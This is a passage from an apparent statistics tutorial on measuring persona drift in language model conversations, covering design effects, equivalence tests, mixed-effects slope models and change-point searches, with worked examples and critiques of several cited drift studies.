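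Collecting more answers per question helps most when random variation between answers is large relative to variation between questions. Wang compared two versions of a coding model during training and found that variation between answers contributed about six times as much standard error as variation between questions. In that case, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the smallest detectable difference to about a quarter of what it is with one answer. In the running example the two variances are nearly equal, so even unlimited answers would cut it by only 28%. Miller's example falls in between. Collecting ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and by his formula unlimited answers would reduce it to 6.6.

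Long conversations can cost far more to produce than short answers, which makes some repetition worthwhile. Call the 20 questions asked at the start and again at the later checkpoint one round. For a fixed budget, the best number of rounds per conversation is

K = √((0.036/0.04) × (cost of a conversation / cost of a round))

If a conversation costs as much as ten rounds, K is 3. Twenty-five conversations with three rounds each would then cost slightly less than 30 conversations with one round each, and would lower the smallest detectable change from 0.141 to 0.128.

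### Counting independent units

The *independent unit* is whatever a researcher samples independently, which in the running example is the conversation. An analysis that ignores this can make the standard error too small, as Miller warns about related questions. In DROP, a reading test, many questions refer to the same passage. For one model, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but the correct figure, which allowed for the shared passages, was 1.34. Questions in the same conversation are related in a similar way, because any effect of that conversation on the model affects the answers to all of them.

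*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. The 30 conversations contain 600 pairs of early and late answers, 20 in each, so m is 20. The change between the two answers in a pair has a variance of 0.72 from noise and 0.04 from differences between conversations. This makes ρ 0.04/0.76, or 0.053, and the design effect 2.0, so the 600 pairs give as much information as 300 independent pairs.

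A test that treats all 600 answers as independent will report a significant average change in about 17% of studies where there is none, instead of the intended 5%. With five answers per question, the design effect is 6.2 and the false-positive rate rises to 43%, even though the additional answers make the estimate more precise.

The mistake can be much larger than this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of personas inside models, counts all paraphrases and repeats of a question as one unit. For one of its measurements, treating every answer as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. The mistake can also invalidate a study's power calculation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) calculated that it needed 55 pairs of results per model to detect a difference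 in scores, and running 36 programming tasks twice gave 72. But the final analysis used the task as the unit, so the planned power no longer applied. With 36 tasks, the smallest detectable difference in correctness was between 3 and 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

The simplest remedy is to average the answers in each conversation into one change, then run an ordinary t-test on the 30 changes. Formulas that adjust the standard error for groups are more flexible but need many groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum and gives false-positive rates of 8% to 12% for 11 to 20 groups. The software library *evalci* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups, which should be conversations in a drift study.

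Conversations are not always independent either. The 57 coding sessions in *ContextEcho* came from only 29 donors. Grouping them by donor widened the interval around the five-judge average gap from 0.053 to 0.066 points, though it still excluded zero. The comparison of 23 models is more seriously limited because all 12 checkpoints come from one session. Its intervals show how much the gap varied during that session, but not how much it would vary between sessions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Ding and colleagues repeated the measurement on two other sessions and found gaps of +0.37 and +0.62, compared with +0.63 on the original.

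### Results that changed with more answers

Ding and colleagues also reran several small measurements with more data, and some of the results shrank or changed direction.

| Measurement | First run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, gap at step 1 | +0.60 (5 answers per condition) | +0.24, interval −0.24 to +0.72 (25 answers) |
| DeepSeek V3, gap at step 8,800, main judge | −1.00 (5 answers) | +0.44, interval +0.22 to +0.66 (125 answers) |
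| DeepSeek V3, same point, GPT-5 judge | −1.00 (5 answers) | +0.54, interval +0.26 to +0.82 (125 answers) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, time per turn on a new coding task, with a real history compared with none | 5.6 times as long (1 run) | 0.91 times as long (3 runs) |

The paper labels both the Haiku and DeepSeek reruns "n=25", but the Haiku rerun has 25 answers per condition and the DeepSeek rerun has 25 per question, or 125 per condition.

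Ding and colleagues conclude that Haiku's immediate shift did not replicate in the rerun. This is fair in that the new interval includes zero, but the interval also includes the first estimate of +0.60, so the rerun did not show that estimate was wrong. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.24, and with five answers the standard error would have been about 0.55. The two estimates differ by 0.36, which is well within the noise. Narrowing the interval to ±0.30 at this checkpoint would take about 64 answers per condition.

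The DeepSeek reversal is harder to attribute to noise alone. By the same reasoning, a gap based on five answers had a standard error of about 0.56, so the original −1.00 lies 2.6 standard errors below the rerun's +0.44. For a model chosen in advance, noise would produce an error that large about 1% of the time. But Ding and colleagues audited 19 models, and about one in six audits of that size would contain at least one such error. The rerun also switched to a provider that didn't return the empty replies seen in the original, so the effects of the new provider and the larger number of answers can't be separated.

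Small studies also exaggerate the changes they detect. In one conversation with one answer per question, a measured change must be at least 0.37 to be significant. If the real change is 0.15, every significant result will be more than twice its real size. Even ten repeats can be too few. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of repeated requests to models for brand recommendations, calculated that ten answers per group gave a 43% to 63% chance of detecting a large effect, and that an 80% chance required 15 to 25 answers per group.

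### Why a non-significant result does not show stability

Suppose a researcher runs ten conversations and finds an average fall of 0.12. The standard error is 0.087, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.29 to a rise of 0.05. The result is not significant, but falls larger than 0.25 are still compatible with the data, so it would be wrong to report that the persona was stable. A non-significant result is not enough to show stability, because a test with very little data can easily miss real drift.

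In an *equivalence test*, the researcher assumes that there is a change large enough to matter and tries to reject that assumption. The usual procedure, which *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) credits to Schuirmann (1987), consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.25, one tests the hypothesis that the score fell by 0.25 or more, and the other that it rose by 0.25 or more. If both p-values are below 0.05, the researcher concludes that the change is smaller than 0.25 in either direction. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between -0.25 and 0.25. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

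Combining this with the ordinary test gives several possible conclusions. In the table, a negative fall is a rise.

| Conversations | Average fall | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.29 | −0.02 to 0.26 | Too little data to tell |
| 30 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No detectable change, and none that matters |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.20 | A real change, but too small to matter |
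| 30 | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.32 | 0.14 to 0.30 | A real change that may or may not matter |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.48 | A real change that matters |

Large studies often detect real changes that are too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Four models differed significantly between the languages, but by no more than 4.8 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test.

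Whether two models count as equivalent can depend heavily on the margin. In the audio study, *Direct Preference Density Alignment*, the 90% interval for the difference between two models ran from +0.002 to +0.229. The models passed as equivalent with the chosen margin of 0.25 but would have failed with 0.22. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* likewise found that small changes in the margin could greatly change the share of comparisons that passed. Publishing the interval lets readers apply their own margin.

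Showing stability takes more data as the real change approaches the margin. In the running example, 30 conversations give an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test if the real average fall is 0.125, half the margin. If the real fall is 0.20, an 80% chance takes about 188 conversations. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about comparing a model with its compressed version, and plans its own sample sizes assuming no difference. It lists the constants 1.64 and 0.84 for 80% power. If its formula adds them in the usual way, the power is only 60%, because when there is no true difference the test can fail in either direction. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives 80%.

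### Does condensing the history reset the persona?

In their larger study, Ding and colleagues measured the gap against filler before and after 169 *compactions*, the points where the software condensed the history. The gap changed by an average of −0.03, a slight move toward the Assistant, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.019. They had set an equivalence margin of 0.08 in advance.

The interval includes zero, so the ordinary test detects no change. For the equivalence test, the standard error is the interval's width divided by 3.92, or 0.093/3.92, which is about 0.024. The estimate is about 2.1 standard errors above −0.08 and 4.6 below +0.08. The one-sided p-values are about 0.02 and far below 0.001, so both tests reject and the change is equivalent to zero within the margin. Even the 95% interval fits inside ±0.08, which supports the same conclusion.

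This is good evidence that compaction does not restore the original persona in Claude Sonnet 5, the model in this test. With an average gap of +0.165, a full reset would have produced a change of about −0.165. The result does not rule out a partial reset, because the lower end of the interval would mean that compaction removed 45% of the drift. The paper gives no reason for choosing a margin of 0.08, which is about half the average gap. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a similar caution about its own equivalence test, noting that a test with a margin as large as the effect of interest cannot rule out an effect of about that size.

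The 169 compactions come from only 42 sessions, so the published interval is too narrow if it treats them as independent. The equivalence result would still hold as long as the correlation between compactions in the same session is below roughly 0.2.

An average change near zero also doesn't show that the persona stayed the same after every compaction or in every conversation. In the running example, the real changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 across conversations. Even if their average were exactly zero, about 11% of conversations would have a real fall of more than 0.25, and about as many would have a real rise of more than 0.25.

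## Testing for change over a conversation

Comparing the start with one later checkpoint ignores the checkpoints in between. In the running example, a researcher could use all six checkpoints by fitting a straight line to the 3,600 answers and testing whether its slope differs from zero. The usual formula for the slope's uncertainty treats every answer as independent, which causes two errors.

Conversations drift at different speeds, so treating answers from the same conversation as independent makes the slope look too certain, as it did for the average change. Questions also differ in their average scores. These differences are the same at every checkpoint, so they cannot create a trend, but including them in the noise makes the slope look less certain than it is.

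Because the two errors work in opposite directions, the false-positive rate depends on how much the questions' averages differ. Suppose the real changes in the running example, which have a standard deviation of 0.2 across conversations, build up steadily over the five later checkpoints. The conversations' slopes then have a standard deviation of 0.04 points per checkpoint. If every question had the same average, the test would find a trend in about 22% of studies with an average slope of zero. That rate would fall to 8% if the questions' averages had a standard deviation of 0.6, and to 2% if they had a standard deviation of 1.0, at which point the test would too often miss real drift.

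### A line for each conversation

A *mixed-effects model* avoids both errors by giving each source of variation its own term:

score = average level + average slope × t + conversation's level + conversation's slope × t + question's level + noise

Here t is the checkpoint number, from 0 at the start to 5. The average level and slope are *fixed effects*, which describe all the conversations together. The terms for individual conversations and questions are *random effects*, which are deviations from the average that the model treats as draws from a normal distribution.

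| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| Average level | The mean score at the start |
| Average slope | The trend that the conversations share, in points per checkpoint |
| Conversation's level | A user or topic that keeps all the scores in a conversation high or low |
| Conversation's slope | Drift that is faster or slower than average |
| Question's level | A question that always scores high or low |
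| Noise | Sampling noise in single answers |

*Analyzing Clustered Data* gives a simpler version for medical studies, with only a level for each participant. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains why psychologists also add terms for test items. Classical methods could treat only one group, usually the participants, as a sample from a larger population. Mixed-effects models can treat both participants and items this way at once.

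The slope test asks whether the average slope could be zero. In the running example, the standard error of the average slope is

√((0.04² + 0.018/17.5) / 30) = 0.0094

Here, 0.018 is the noise variance of a 20-question mean, and 17.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the six checkpoints from their midpoint. If the fitted slope is −0.03 points per checkpoint, the average score falls by 0.15 over the conversation, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.25. Using all six checkpoints lowers the smallest detectable fall only from 0.141 to 0.131, because it reduces only the sampling noise.

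A significant slope is evidence that scores change on average, but it doesn't show that every conversation drifts or what causes the change. To test whether content causes the trend, the researcher has to compare the average slope with that of filler conversations.

Answers to some questions may also drift faster than answers to others. To draw conclusions beyond these 20 questions, the researcher needs to include a slope for each question in the statistical model too. Suppose the questions' slopes also have a standard deviation of 0.04. The standard error of the average slope then rises from 0.0094 to 0.013, and a test that left out this variation would have a false-positive rate of about 16%.

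The model also improves estimates for single conversations by pulling each one toward the average. In the running example, about 61% of the variance in the fitted slopes comes from real differences between conversations, and the rest is noise. If the average slope is zero and the line fitted to one conversation alone falls by 0.10 per checkpoint, the model's estimate is a fall of 0.06.

### What happens without the conversation slopes

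Many researchers give each conversation its own level but not its own slope. In the running example, this brings the false-positive rate back to 22%. Collecting five answers per question instead of one raises it to about 51%, because the extra answers make the estimate of each conversation's trend more precise, but the model still fits the same trend to all conversations.

Simulations in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* show the same pattern in a psychology experiment with several conditions. With 4, 8 and 16 repetitions, a model with levels only gave false-positive rates of 7%, 12% and 20%, while the model with all the slopes stayed between 5% and 6%. With 16 repetitions, the simpler model detected a real effect 87% of the time, compared with 69% for the model with all the slopes. After correction for false positives, both detected it about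 65% of the time, so the simpler model's apparent advantage came from its higher false-positive rate.

In simulations of repeated measurements on mice, *Accessible analysis of longitudinal data with linear mixed effects models* found that when slopes varied between mice, only the model with random slopes kept the false-positive rate at its intended level. When neither levels nor slopes varied, that model's false-positive rate was slightly too low, and it lost a little power. For a drift study, the protection against false positives is worth this small loss of power, and *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* also recommends random slopes as standard practice.

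Differences in slope between people can matter even when their variance looks tiny, because they accumulate over sessions. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who used a language model over several sessions and modelled how close they felt to it. The variance was 4.77 for people's levels and 0.12 for their slopes. These correspond to standard deviations of 2.2 points for levels and 0.35 points per session for slopes, so after about six sessions the differences in slope would create as much spread as the differences in level.

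### Short scales, ceilings and neighbouring checkpoints

The model above assumes that scores can take any value, which is a reasonable approximation for a 20-question mean but a poor one for a single rating from 1 to 5. A *cumulative-logit model* instead describes the probability of each rating. It assumes an underlying position η that moves along a line, with fixed thresholds between neighbouring ratings:

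P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(η − threshold k))

η contains all the terms of the mixed-effects model, including the slopes. Suppose a question starts with probabilities of 0.20, 0.64 and 0.16 for "3", "4" and "5". If η falls by 0.5, the average rating drops by 0.15 points. For a question that starts with a 95% chance of "5" and a 5% chance of "4", the same fall in η lowers the average by only 0.03. In a model of the raw scores, the second question's drift would therefore be a fifth as large as the first's.

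The cumulative-logit model has two drawbacks. Its slope is in log-odds, so the researcher has to convert it to points to compare it with the smallest change that matters. It also assumes that the whole distribution moves in one direction. If a language model that always answered "4" begins to split its answers equally between "3" and "5", η will not change.

A statistical test cannot detect a change that the scores don't reflect. In a side experiment, Ding and colleagues tested whether a short reminder would help a drifted model follow strict output formats. All 900 answers in their first attempt passed, including those without the reminder, so the reminder could not raise the pass rate. They then wrote nine harder tasks and kept the four that the model passed between 30% and 90% of the time in a pilot. A persona study can screen its probes in the same way.

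A difficult topic that shifts the persona at one checkpoint may still affect it at the next. Suppose a conversation's deviations from its trend line have a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints, 0.25 between checkpoints two apart, and so on. For a line through six checkpoints, the true standard error of the slope is then about 1.6 times the one an ordinary regression gives, so temporary wandering in one conversation can easily look like a trend.

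Testing the average slope over many conversations is much safer. The researcher can fit a separate line to each of the 30 conversations and run a t-test on the 30 slopes. Any wandering spreads those slopes out, and the t-test measures that spread directly. With complete data and the same checkpoints in every conversation, this gives essentially the same result as the mixed-effects model. The mixed-effects model is more useful when conversations differ in length, because it gives less weight to slopes based on few checkpoints.

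When judges reread all the earlier turns at each checkpoint, as in *Stable Personas*, the overlap also makes successive ratings correlated.

### When the model cannot be fitted

Estimating a level and a slope for every conversation takes a lot of data. The software sometimes fails to settle on an answer (a *convergence failure*) or estimates that a variance is exactly zero or a correlation exactly 1 or −1 (a *singular fit*). *Fixed or random?* simulated data from two to eight mountain ranges and found that singular fits produced too many false positives when there were few ranges.

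When the model fails to fit, the usual response is to simplify it. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* points out that the slope under test is the one term that cannot safely be dropped. A better first step is to keep the slopes and assume that they are unrelated to the levels. If that model fails too, the t-test on separate slopes still works.

*The pleasure of effort*, a study of how people's facial muscles respond to mental challenges, dropped the individual slopes from its model and then checked whether this caused false positives. The researchers replaced the measurements with random numbers 5,000 times and found error rates between 5.2% and 5.5%. But the false positives come from differences in how participants respond to difficulty, and the random numbers, as described, contained no such differences, so the check was very unlikely to detect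 a problem. A proper simulation would set the average slope to zero and let the individual slopes vary by a realistic amount.

### 1,200 conversations with a simulated student

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, by Leins, Haase and colleagues, is a good example of a large-scale slope analysis. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played students with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who told a friend about their school day. Each combination of model and symptom level had 25 conversations in each of six conditions, 1,200 in total. Every conversation had 28 turns and seven checkpoints.

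In five conditions, the software inserted a corrective prompt that applied only to the student's next reply. The prompt was the full persona description, a two-sentence reminder or a tailored instruction. A separate model wrote the tailored instruction after seeing which symptoms had become too weak or too strong. The full description and the reminder came either after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6 or whenever the ratings had moved far enough from their starting point. The tailored instruction came only when the ratings had moved that far.

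Leins and colleagues first looked for the shape of the decline in the 200 control conversations. They compared statistical models by AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The AIC was 8,893 for a straight line, 8,724 for a logarithmic curve, 8,711 for a separate mean at each checkpoint, and 8,706 for a line with a bend at checkpoint 2. They placed the bend there because the first prompts could not affect ratings until checkpoint 3, so they did not have to search the data for the best position.

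The bend matters because the control conversations lost about 8 of the 19.9 points they lost overall between the first two checkpoints, then 2.39 points per checkpoint after that. A straight line from start to end would have shown a constant decline of 3.3 points per checkpoint, understating the early drop and overstating the later decline.

The model gave each condition its own slope before and after the bend, and each conversation its own level and slope. This table shows the average ratings and the slopes after the bend:

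| Condition | First rating | Last rating | Later slope | Difference from control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 0.53 (0.27 to 0.79) |
| Reminder, after a shift | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 0.65 (0.39 to 0.91) |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 0.83 (0.57 to 1.09) |
| Full description, after a shift | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 0.92 (0.66 to 1.18) |
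| Tailored instruction, after a shift | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 2.07 (1.81 to 2.33) |

All five differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The tailored instruction reduced the later decline by 87%, but that figure excludes the drop that occurred before any prompt could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the average rating fell by 7.7 points instead of 19.9, a 61% smaller drop. The model that wrote the instructions saw the symptom list the judges used, so some of the benefit may reflect better scores on that list rather than a more faithful persona.

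A slope can also hide the pattern within a condition. With the full description on a fixed schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.82 from one checkpoint to the next when a prompt came between them, and fell by 5.19 when none did. The ratings zigzagged, and because a low point fell at checkpoint 2 and a high point at checkpoint 7, the fitted line tilts upward by roughly 0.2 points per checkpoint, about a quarter of the condition's advantage over the control. The same tilt may have hidden a small benefit of sending prompts after a shift. The overall slopes of the two timing methods did not differ significantly, but prompts sent after a shift gave better ratings at checkpoints 4 and 6, where the fixed schedule had its low points.

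The bottom of the scale probably had the opposite effect. By the end, control ratings averaged 7.6 on a scale that stops at 0, so many conversations had little room left to fall. This would make the control's decline look slower, and the benefit of the prompts look smaller, than on a longer scale.

Leins and colleagues repeated their analysis after subtracting each conversation's first score from all its scores. The result was almost certain to agree with the main analysis, because subtracting the same number from every score in a conversation moves its line up or down without changing the slope. The re-analysis does not test whether conversations that start higher also fall faster.

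Leins and colleagues also report that several fits were singular, including the one that compared the three kinds of prompt sent after a shift. The slopes barely changed when they tried other fitting methods or assumed that levels and slopes were unrelated, but in a balanced design like this one, the average slopes hardly depend on the random effects. The standard errors depend on them more, and the paper acknowledges that these checks do not show that every variance estimate is adequate. The main conclusion has some margin for error, because even the weakest of the five effects is 4.0 standard errors from zero. The true standard error would have to be more than 1.5 times the reported one for that effect to lose significance.

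In separate analyses of the two personas, reminders significantly slowed the decline of the high-intensity persona but not of the moderate one. Concluding that reminders work better for strong personas would require a direct test of the difference between the two effects. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that this difference is not significant for either timing method.

The analysis let the four models differ in level but not in rate of decline. This does not favour any condition, since every condition used each model equally often. But the published slopes are averages over four deliberately chosen models in one scenario, so they cannot show that the prompts worked in each model or would work in others.

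### Flipping signs and resampling conversations

Two simpler methods don't require random effects to be normally distributed. Both first reduce each conversation to one number, such as its slope.

The *sign-flip test* assumes that, without average drift, the slopes are spread symmetrically around zero, so a fall is as likely as an equally large rise. The researcher flips the signs of a random selection of the 30 slopes, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed average. To compare two conditions, the researcher instead shuffles the condition labels among the conversations. Shuffling the checkpoints within a conversation is not a safe substitute, because neighbouring checkpoints may be correlated.

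This test requires at least six conversations to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05. With five, there are only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.063.

A *cluster bootstrap* gives a confidence interval for the average slope. The researcher draws 30 conversations at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, keeps each conversation's answers together, and computes the average slope. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. The interval is about 6% too narrow with 30 conversations and 37% too narrow with five, so this method also works poorly for very small studies.

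In their study of stored user facts, Fang and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole questions 10,000 times. They divided each effect by the spread of answers after meaningless text, and recalculated that spread in every resample. The confidence interval therefore reflects uncertainty in both the effect and the noise measurement.

The number used to summarize each conversation determines what the test can detect. *SPASM* uses the area under the drift curve, which cannot distinguish a steady trend from a constant shift. A score that stays at 0.10 and one that climbs steadily from 0 to 0.20 have the same area but different slopes.

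### What ContextEcho's intervals cover

A bootstrap interval supports conclusions only about what the researcher resampled. In the comparison of 23 models, Ding and colleagues resampled checkpoints from a single session. Neighbouring checkpoints may be too alike to support firm conclusions even about that session. In a later test on ten sessions, the average gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was +0.62, compared with +0.83 in the single session.

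Their significance tests on single sessions have a similar scope. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap of +0.37 in a manuscript-writing session had a p-value of 0.017. The test separately flipped the sign of the difference in each of 60 pairs of scores, but these pairs came from only five questions, each asked at 12 checkpoints. If the test had flipped all 12 differences for a question together, the p-value could not have been below 0.063. The gap was positive in all three sessions tested with this model, but a test that flipped whole sessions could not give a p-value below 0.25 with only three sessions.

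The larger study supports wider claims because Ding and colleagues resampled whole sessions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap is +0.165, with an interval from about 0.13 to 0.20. Resampling donors instead of sessions gives nearly the same interval. The interval applies to coding sessions like those the donors contributed, with this model and this judge.

Variance shares can make session differences seem less important than they are. Ding and colleagues also compared the length of replies to simple formatting requests after real sessions and after filler. Across three sessions and four models, differences between sessions explained only 2.9% of the variance in the logarithm of the length ratio. They conclude that no single session's style drives the result, which is reasonable, since replies were longer after the real history in all three. But session differences still cause most of the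 uncertainty in the average log ratio. The variance within sessions is 1.634, but averaging over 1,140 pairs of replies reduces its contribution to the variance of the average to 0.0014. The variance between sessions is only 0.048, but it contributes 0.016, more than ten times as much, because there are only three sessions to average over.

### A trend or a stable level

A persona can also fluctuate around a stable level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift generally takes this form. Their models played customers of a shop or an airline, or rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user asked for a different style. At each turn, the researchers measured how much the model's next-word probabilities diverged from GPT-4.1's given the same history. This divergence, D, is zero only if the two models' probabilities are identical.

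To test for a stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

D(next turn) − D(this turn) = a + b × D(this turn) + noise

If b is negative, high values tend to be followed by a fall and low values by a rise. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force that pulls the model back toward a stable level of −a/b. All their estimates of b were negative:

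| Model | Reminders of the goal | b | Estimated stable level | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

But pure noise gives the same result. If D is a fixed level plus independent noise at every turn, an unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one, because the next draw doesn't depend on it. The slope b is then exactly −1 and the line explains half the variance, which is very close to the table's figures for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders. These results are consistent with a stable level, but they are not evidence of a force that maintains it.

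A negative b does not rule out a trend either. Suppose the 20-question mean in the running example falls by 0.05 points per checkpoint, with the usual sampling noise. The same calculation gives a b of about −0.8 and a "stable level" 0.16 points below the start, but the score would pass that level before the last checkpoint and keep falling.

The estimates also rest on very little data. Each line was probably fitted to one averaged series of eight turns, because the published rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, as they would be if each came from seven changes. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, a b of −2.44 would make each deviation 1.44 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction, so the deviations would grow instead of settling. The paper's text says that reminders consistently lowered the stable level, but for the 70B model it rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The text also reports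 correlations stronger than −0.7, but the paper's table includes −0.32 and −0.54.

The raw divergences are better evidence for a stable level, since they stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns in the customer conversations. But a stable divergence from another model doesn't necessarily mean a stable amount of drift, because two different models would give different probabilities even at the first turn.

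Showing that a level is stable requires an equivalence test on the slope. If the smallest change that matters is 0.25 over five checkpoints, the slope must lie between −0.05 and 0.05 per checkpoint. With 30 conversations, the slope's 90% interval extends about 0.016 on either side of the estimate, so any estimate between −0.034 and 0.034 would pass. A finding of stability applies only to conversations of the length tested. The simulated students were still declining at turn 28, long after an eight-turn study would have ended.

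Trends and levels can also differ by topic. Lu and colleagues found that in philosophy and therapy-like conversations, models' internal activity often started further from the Assistant persona or moved away from it over time. In writing conversations, it sometimes started further away and then moved back, while in coding conversations it stayed stable. A single slope averaged over these topics would describe none of them well.

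| Claim | Analysis that can support it |
|---|---|
| The persona drifts steadily | Average slope, with a separate slope for each conversation |
| The content causes the drift | Difference between the slopes after real content and after filler |
| The persona drops early, then declines more slowly | A line with a bend fixed in advance, or a separate mean for each checkpoint |
| The persona shifts at once and stays there | Difference in level from a control, plus an equivalence test on the slope |
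| The persona fluctuates around a stable level | Equivalence test on the slope, plus the correlation between neighbouring deviations |
| Some conversations drift and others do not | Variance of the conversation slopes |

The choice of test matters for Claude Sonnet 5, whose average gap in Ding and colleagues' sessions ranged from −0.13 to +0.36. This shift was already present at the first checkpoint, so a test of the slope alone would have missed it.

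## Finding when a change began and raising alarms

A slope shows how fast a persona moves on average, but not when the movement began. The timing can point to a cause, such as a change of topic just before the scores dropped. Once a conversation has finished, the researcher can look for the change using all the checkpoints, but during a live conversation they have to decide at each checkpoint whether to raise an alarm, using only the scores so far.

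### Searching a finished conversation

The simplest search splits the conversation at every possible point, compares the average score before and after each split, and keeps the split with the largest difference relative to its standard error. Suppose the six 20-question means in one conversation are 3.90, 3.95, 3.85, 3.60, 3.55 and 3.65. Each has a standard error of 0.134, which gives these results:

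| Change between | Fall in average score | Standard error | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and checkpoint 1 | 0.18 | 0.147 | 1.22 |
| Checkpoints 1 and 2 | 0.26 | 0.116 | 2.26 |
| Checkpoints 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.110 | 2.74 |
| Checkpoints 3 and 4 | 0.23 | 0.116 | 1.94 |
| Checkpoints 4 and 5 | 0.12 | 0.147 | 0.82 |

The best split is between checkpoints 2 and 3, with a difference of 2.74 standard errors. If the researcher had chosen that split in advance, the p-value would be 0.006. But the researcher picked the best of five splits, and in conversations without drift, the largest of the five differences exceeds 1.96 standard errors about 18% of the time. To keep false positives at 5%, the threshold has to rise to about 2.5 standard errors. The drop in the table still exceeds that threshold, with a corrected p-value of about 0.03.

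This threshold assumes that the noise has a known size and is independent from one checkpoint to the next. A safer method is to run the same search on conversations without drift, such as filler controls, and record the score of the best split in each. The threshold is then the score that only 5% of those conversations exceed.

Shuffling the six checkpoint means of one conversation can't replace this comparison. Even if the three highest means come first, one in ten of the 720 possible orders separates high from low equally well, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10. The minimum is 0.057 with seven checkpoints and drops below 0.05 only with eight. The researcher can instead shuffle the six answers to each question separately, which gives far more possible orders. This is valid only if the persona doesn't vary from checkpoint to checkpoint for other reasons.

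### How little a few checkpoints can locate

Detecting a change is easier than finding where it began. If the true score drops by 0.30 between checkpoints 2 and 3, even a researcher who knew the exact levels before and after the drop would choose the right interval only about 72% of the time. If the checkpoints are 200 turns apart, even the right interval only narrows the start of the change to those 200 turns.

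The search also picks a split when the score has no abrupt change. If the score falls steadily by 0.06 per checkpoint, the averages before and after any split differ by the same 0.18. The search picks the middle split because its two averages are the most precise, although the score fell no faster there than elsewhere. The researcher should therefore compare the fit of a step with that of a straight line before reporting an onset.

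Averaging over conversations can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose the score in every conversation drops abruptly by 0.50, and the drop is equally likely to fall in any of the five gaps between six checkpoints. The average over many conversations then falls in a straight line, by 0.10 per checkpoint. Plots of single conversations, or of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints in each one, would show the abrupt drops.

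If the conversations were saved, the researcher can add checkpoints later. They can copy the history up to a turn halfway between checkpoints 2 and 3, ask the 20 questions there, and see whether the answers match the earlier or the later level. Repeating this in the half that contains the change narrows 200 turns to one in eight steps. With five answers per question and a drop of 0.30, each step has about a 0.6% chance of picking the wrong half, which adds up to about 5% over all eight. The search takes 800 new answers, and it works only if the change was abrupt and the provider still serves the same model version.

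### Giving each possible onset a probability

A Bayesian change-point model assigns a probability to every possible position of the change, which describes the uncertainty much better than naming the best split. The researcher has to state beforehand how large changes are likely to be. Suppose the change is equally likely to fall in any gap between checkpoints, and its size follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25. If the conversation above contained one change, the probability that it came between checkpoints 2 and 3 is 57%, compared with 21% for the gap before and 12% for the gap after.

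The same calculation can test whether any change occurred. The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the data are if there was a change than if there was none. Here it is about 3.3, which is modest evidence of a change. If the researcher had expected much larger changes, with a standard deviation of one point, the Bayes factor would be only 1.4. A report should therefore give the assumed sizes of change with the result.

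In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of model to single answers from GPT-3.5. They took one answer to each question, stopped it at every token, and had GPT-3.5 finish it 30 times for each likely next token. This gave the probability of each final answer at every point in the text. They then measured how far these probabilities had moved from their starting values, and fitted a model that divides the series of distances into segments, each with its own level and slope.

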